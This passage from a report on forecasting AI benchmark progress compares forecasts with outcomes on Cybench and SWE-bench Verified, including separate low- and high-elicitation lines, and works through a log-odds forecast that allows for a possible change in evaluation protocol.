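The survey had a clearer baseline error on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. It listed the best score as 35% because the organisers did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1. The median forecast was 62% and the outcome was 82%. If forecasters had expected the same log-odds gain from 45%, their median forecast would have been 71%, so the outdated baseline would explain less than half of the miss.

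### Forecasting low and high elicitation separately

In early 2025, a research team published two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, one for the best agents available and one for general-purpose agents with low elicitation, meaning little effort to get the best out of the model. The team used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which comes from people's votes between pairs of answers, and then used the rating to predict its benchmark score. They chose this method after testing six methods on past results from 38 models.

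| | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the start of 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| Outcome | About 78% | 80.9% |
| Forecast date for reaching 90% | January 2028 | About March 2026 |
| Outcome | By September 2026 | April 2026 |

The first low-elicitation outcome is Claude Opus 4.5's score of 77.8% to 79% in three public scaffolds, according to Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, which collects published results. The second is the 97% that Vals AI lists for Claude Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent on September 1, 2026. The April date comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which the results site CodeSOTA also lists at 93.9%.

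The high-elicitation forecast was 6 points too high for the start of 2026, but its date for reaching 90% was only about a month early. The low-elicitation forecast was about 24 points too low and at least 16 months late. A bare scaffold only approximates what the team meant by low elicitation. The team also warned that its method might be too conservative because it left out recent gains from longer reasoning. Models had also seen some of these tasks in training, which inflates the later scores on both lines.

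The gap between the two lines is more informative. The team expected a gap of 33 points at the start of 2026, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 3 points less in mini-SWE-agent than in Anthropic's own setup. The team could see this error because it forecast the two levels separately. The error suggests that forecasters should predict how the gap will change as well as the two trends. CAIS's tests of GPT-5.4 also support this, since a better scaffold helped the strongest model least.

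### A worked forecast

Suppose the best model scores 40% on a benchmark today, and scores under a fixed protocol have been rising by 1.0 log-odds a year. A forecaster wants to predict the best published score a year from now, under whatever protocol developers are using then.

The log-odds of 40% are −0.41, so the trend puts next year's score at 0.59, or 64.4%. The forecaster gives next year's gain a standard deviation of 0.3. They also see a 30% chance that developers will switch to a more generous protocol. The switch would add 0.7, about what voting added for Minerva on MATH, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If it happens, the central forecast is 1.29, or 78.5%, and the combined standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42.

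| | Same protocol | New protocol | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Median score | 64.4% | 78.5% | 67.5% |
| 90% interval | 53–75% | 64–88% | 54–85% |
| Chance of a score above 75% | 5% | 68% | 24% |

The combined chance of beating 75% is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 68%, or about 24%. Most of it comes from the possible protocol switch. A forecaster who extended only the fixed-protocol trend would say 5%, which would be right if the question fixed the protocol.

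The forecast depends heavily on the 30% chance of a switch. If that chance were 10%, the chance of beating 75% would be 11%, and at 50% it would be 36%. Forecasters can estimate the chance of a switch from how often developers have changed the protocol before, but should leave out changes that affect only the noise, such as moving from 25 trials to five. They should estimate the size of the switch's effect from paired scores, preferably for recent models. If evaluators might also adopt a stricter protocol, that possibility needs its own column with a negative effect.

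Suppose the year ends with a published score of 78% under the new protocol. The trend predicted 64.4%, so a forecaster without the protocol record would probably conclude that progress had sped up. Subtracting 0.7 from the score's log-odds gives 63.8%, which is close to the trend's prediction.
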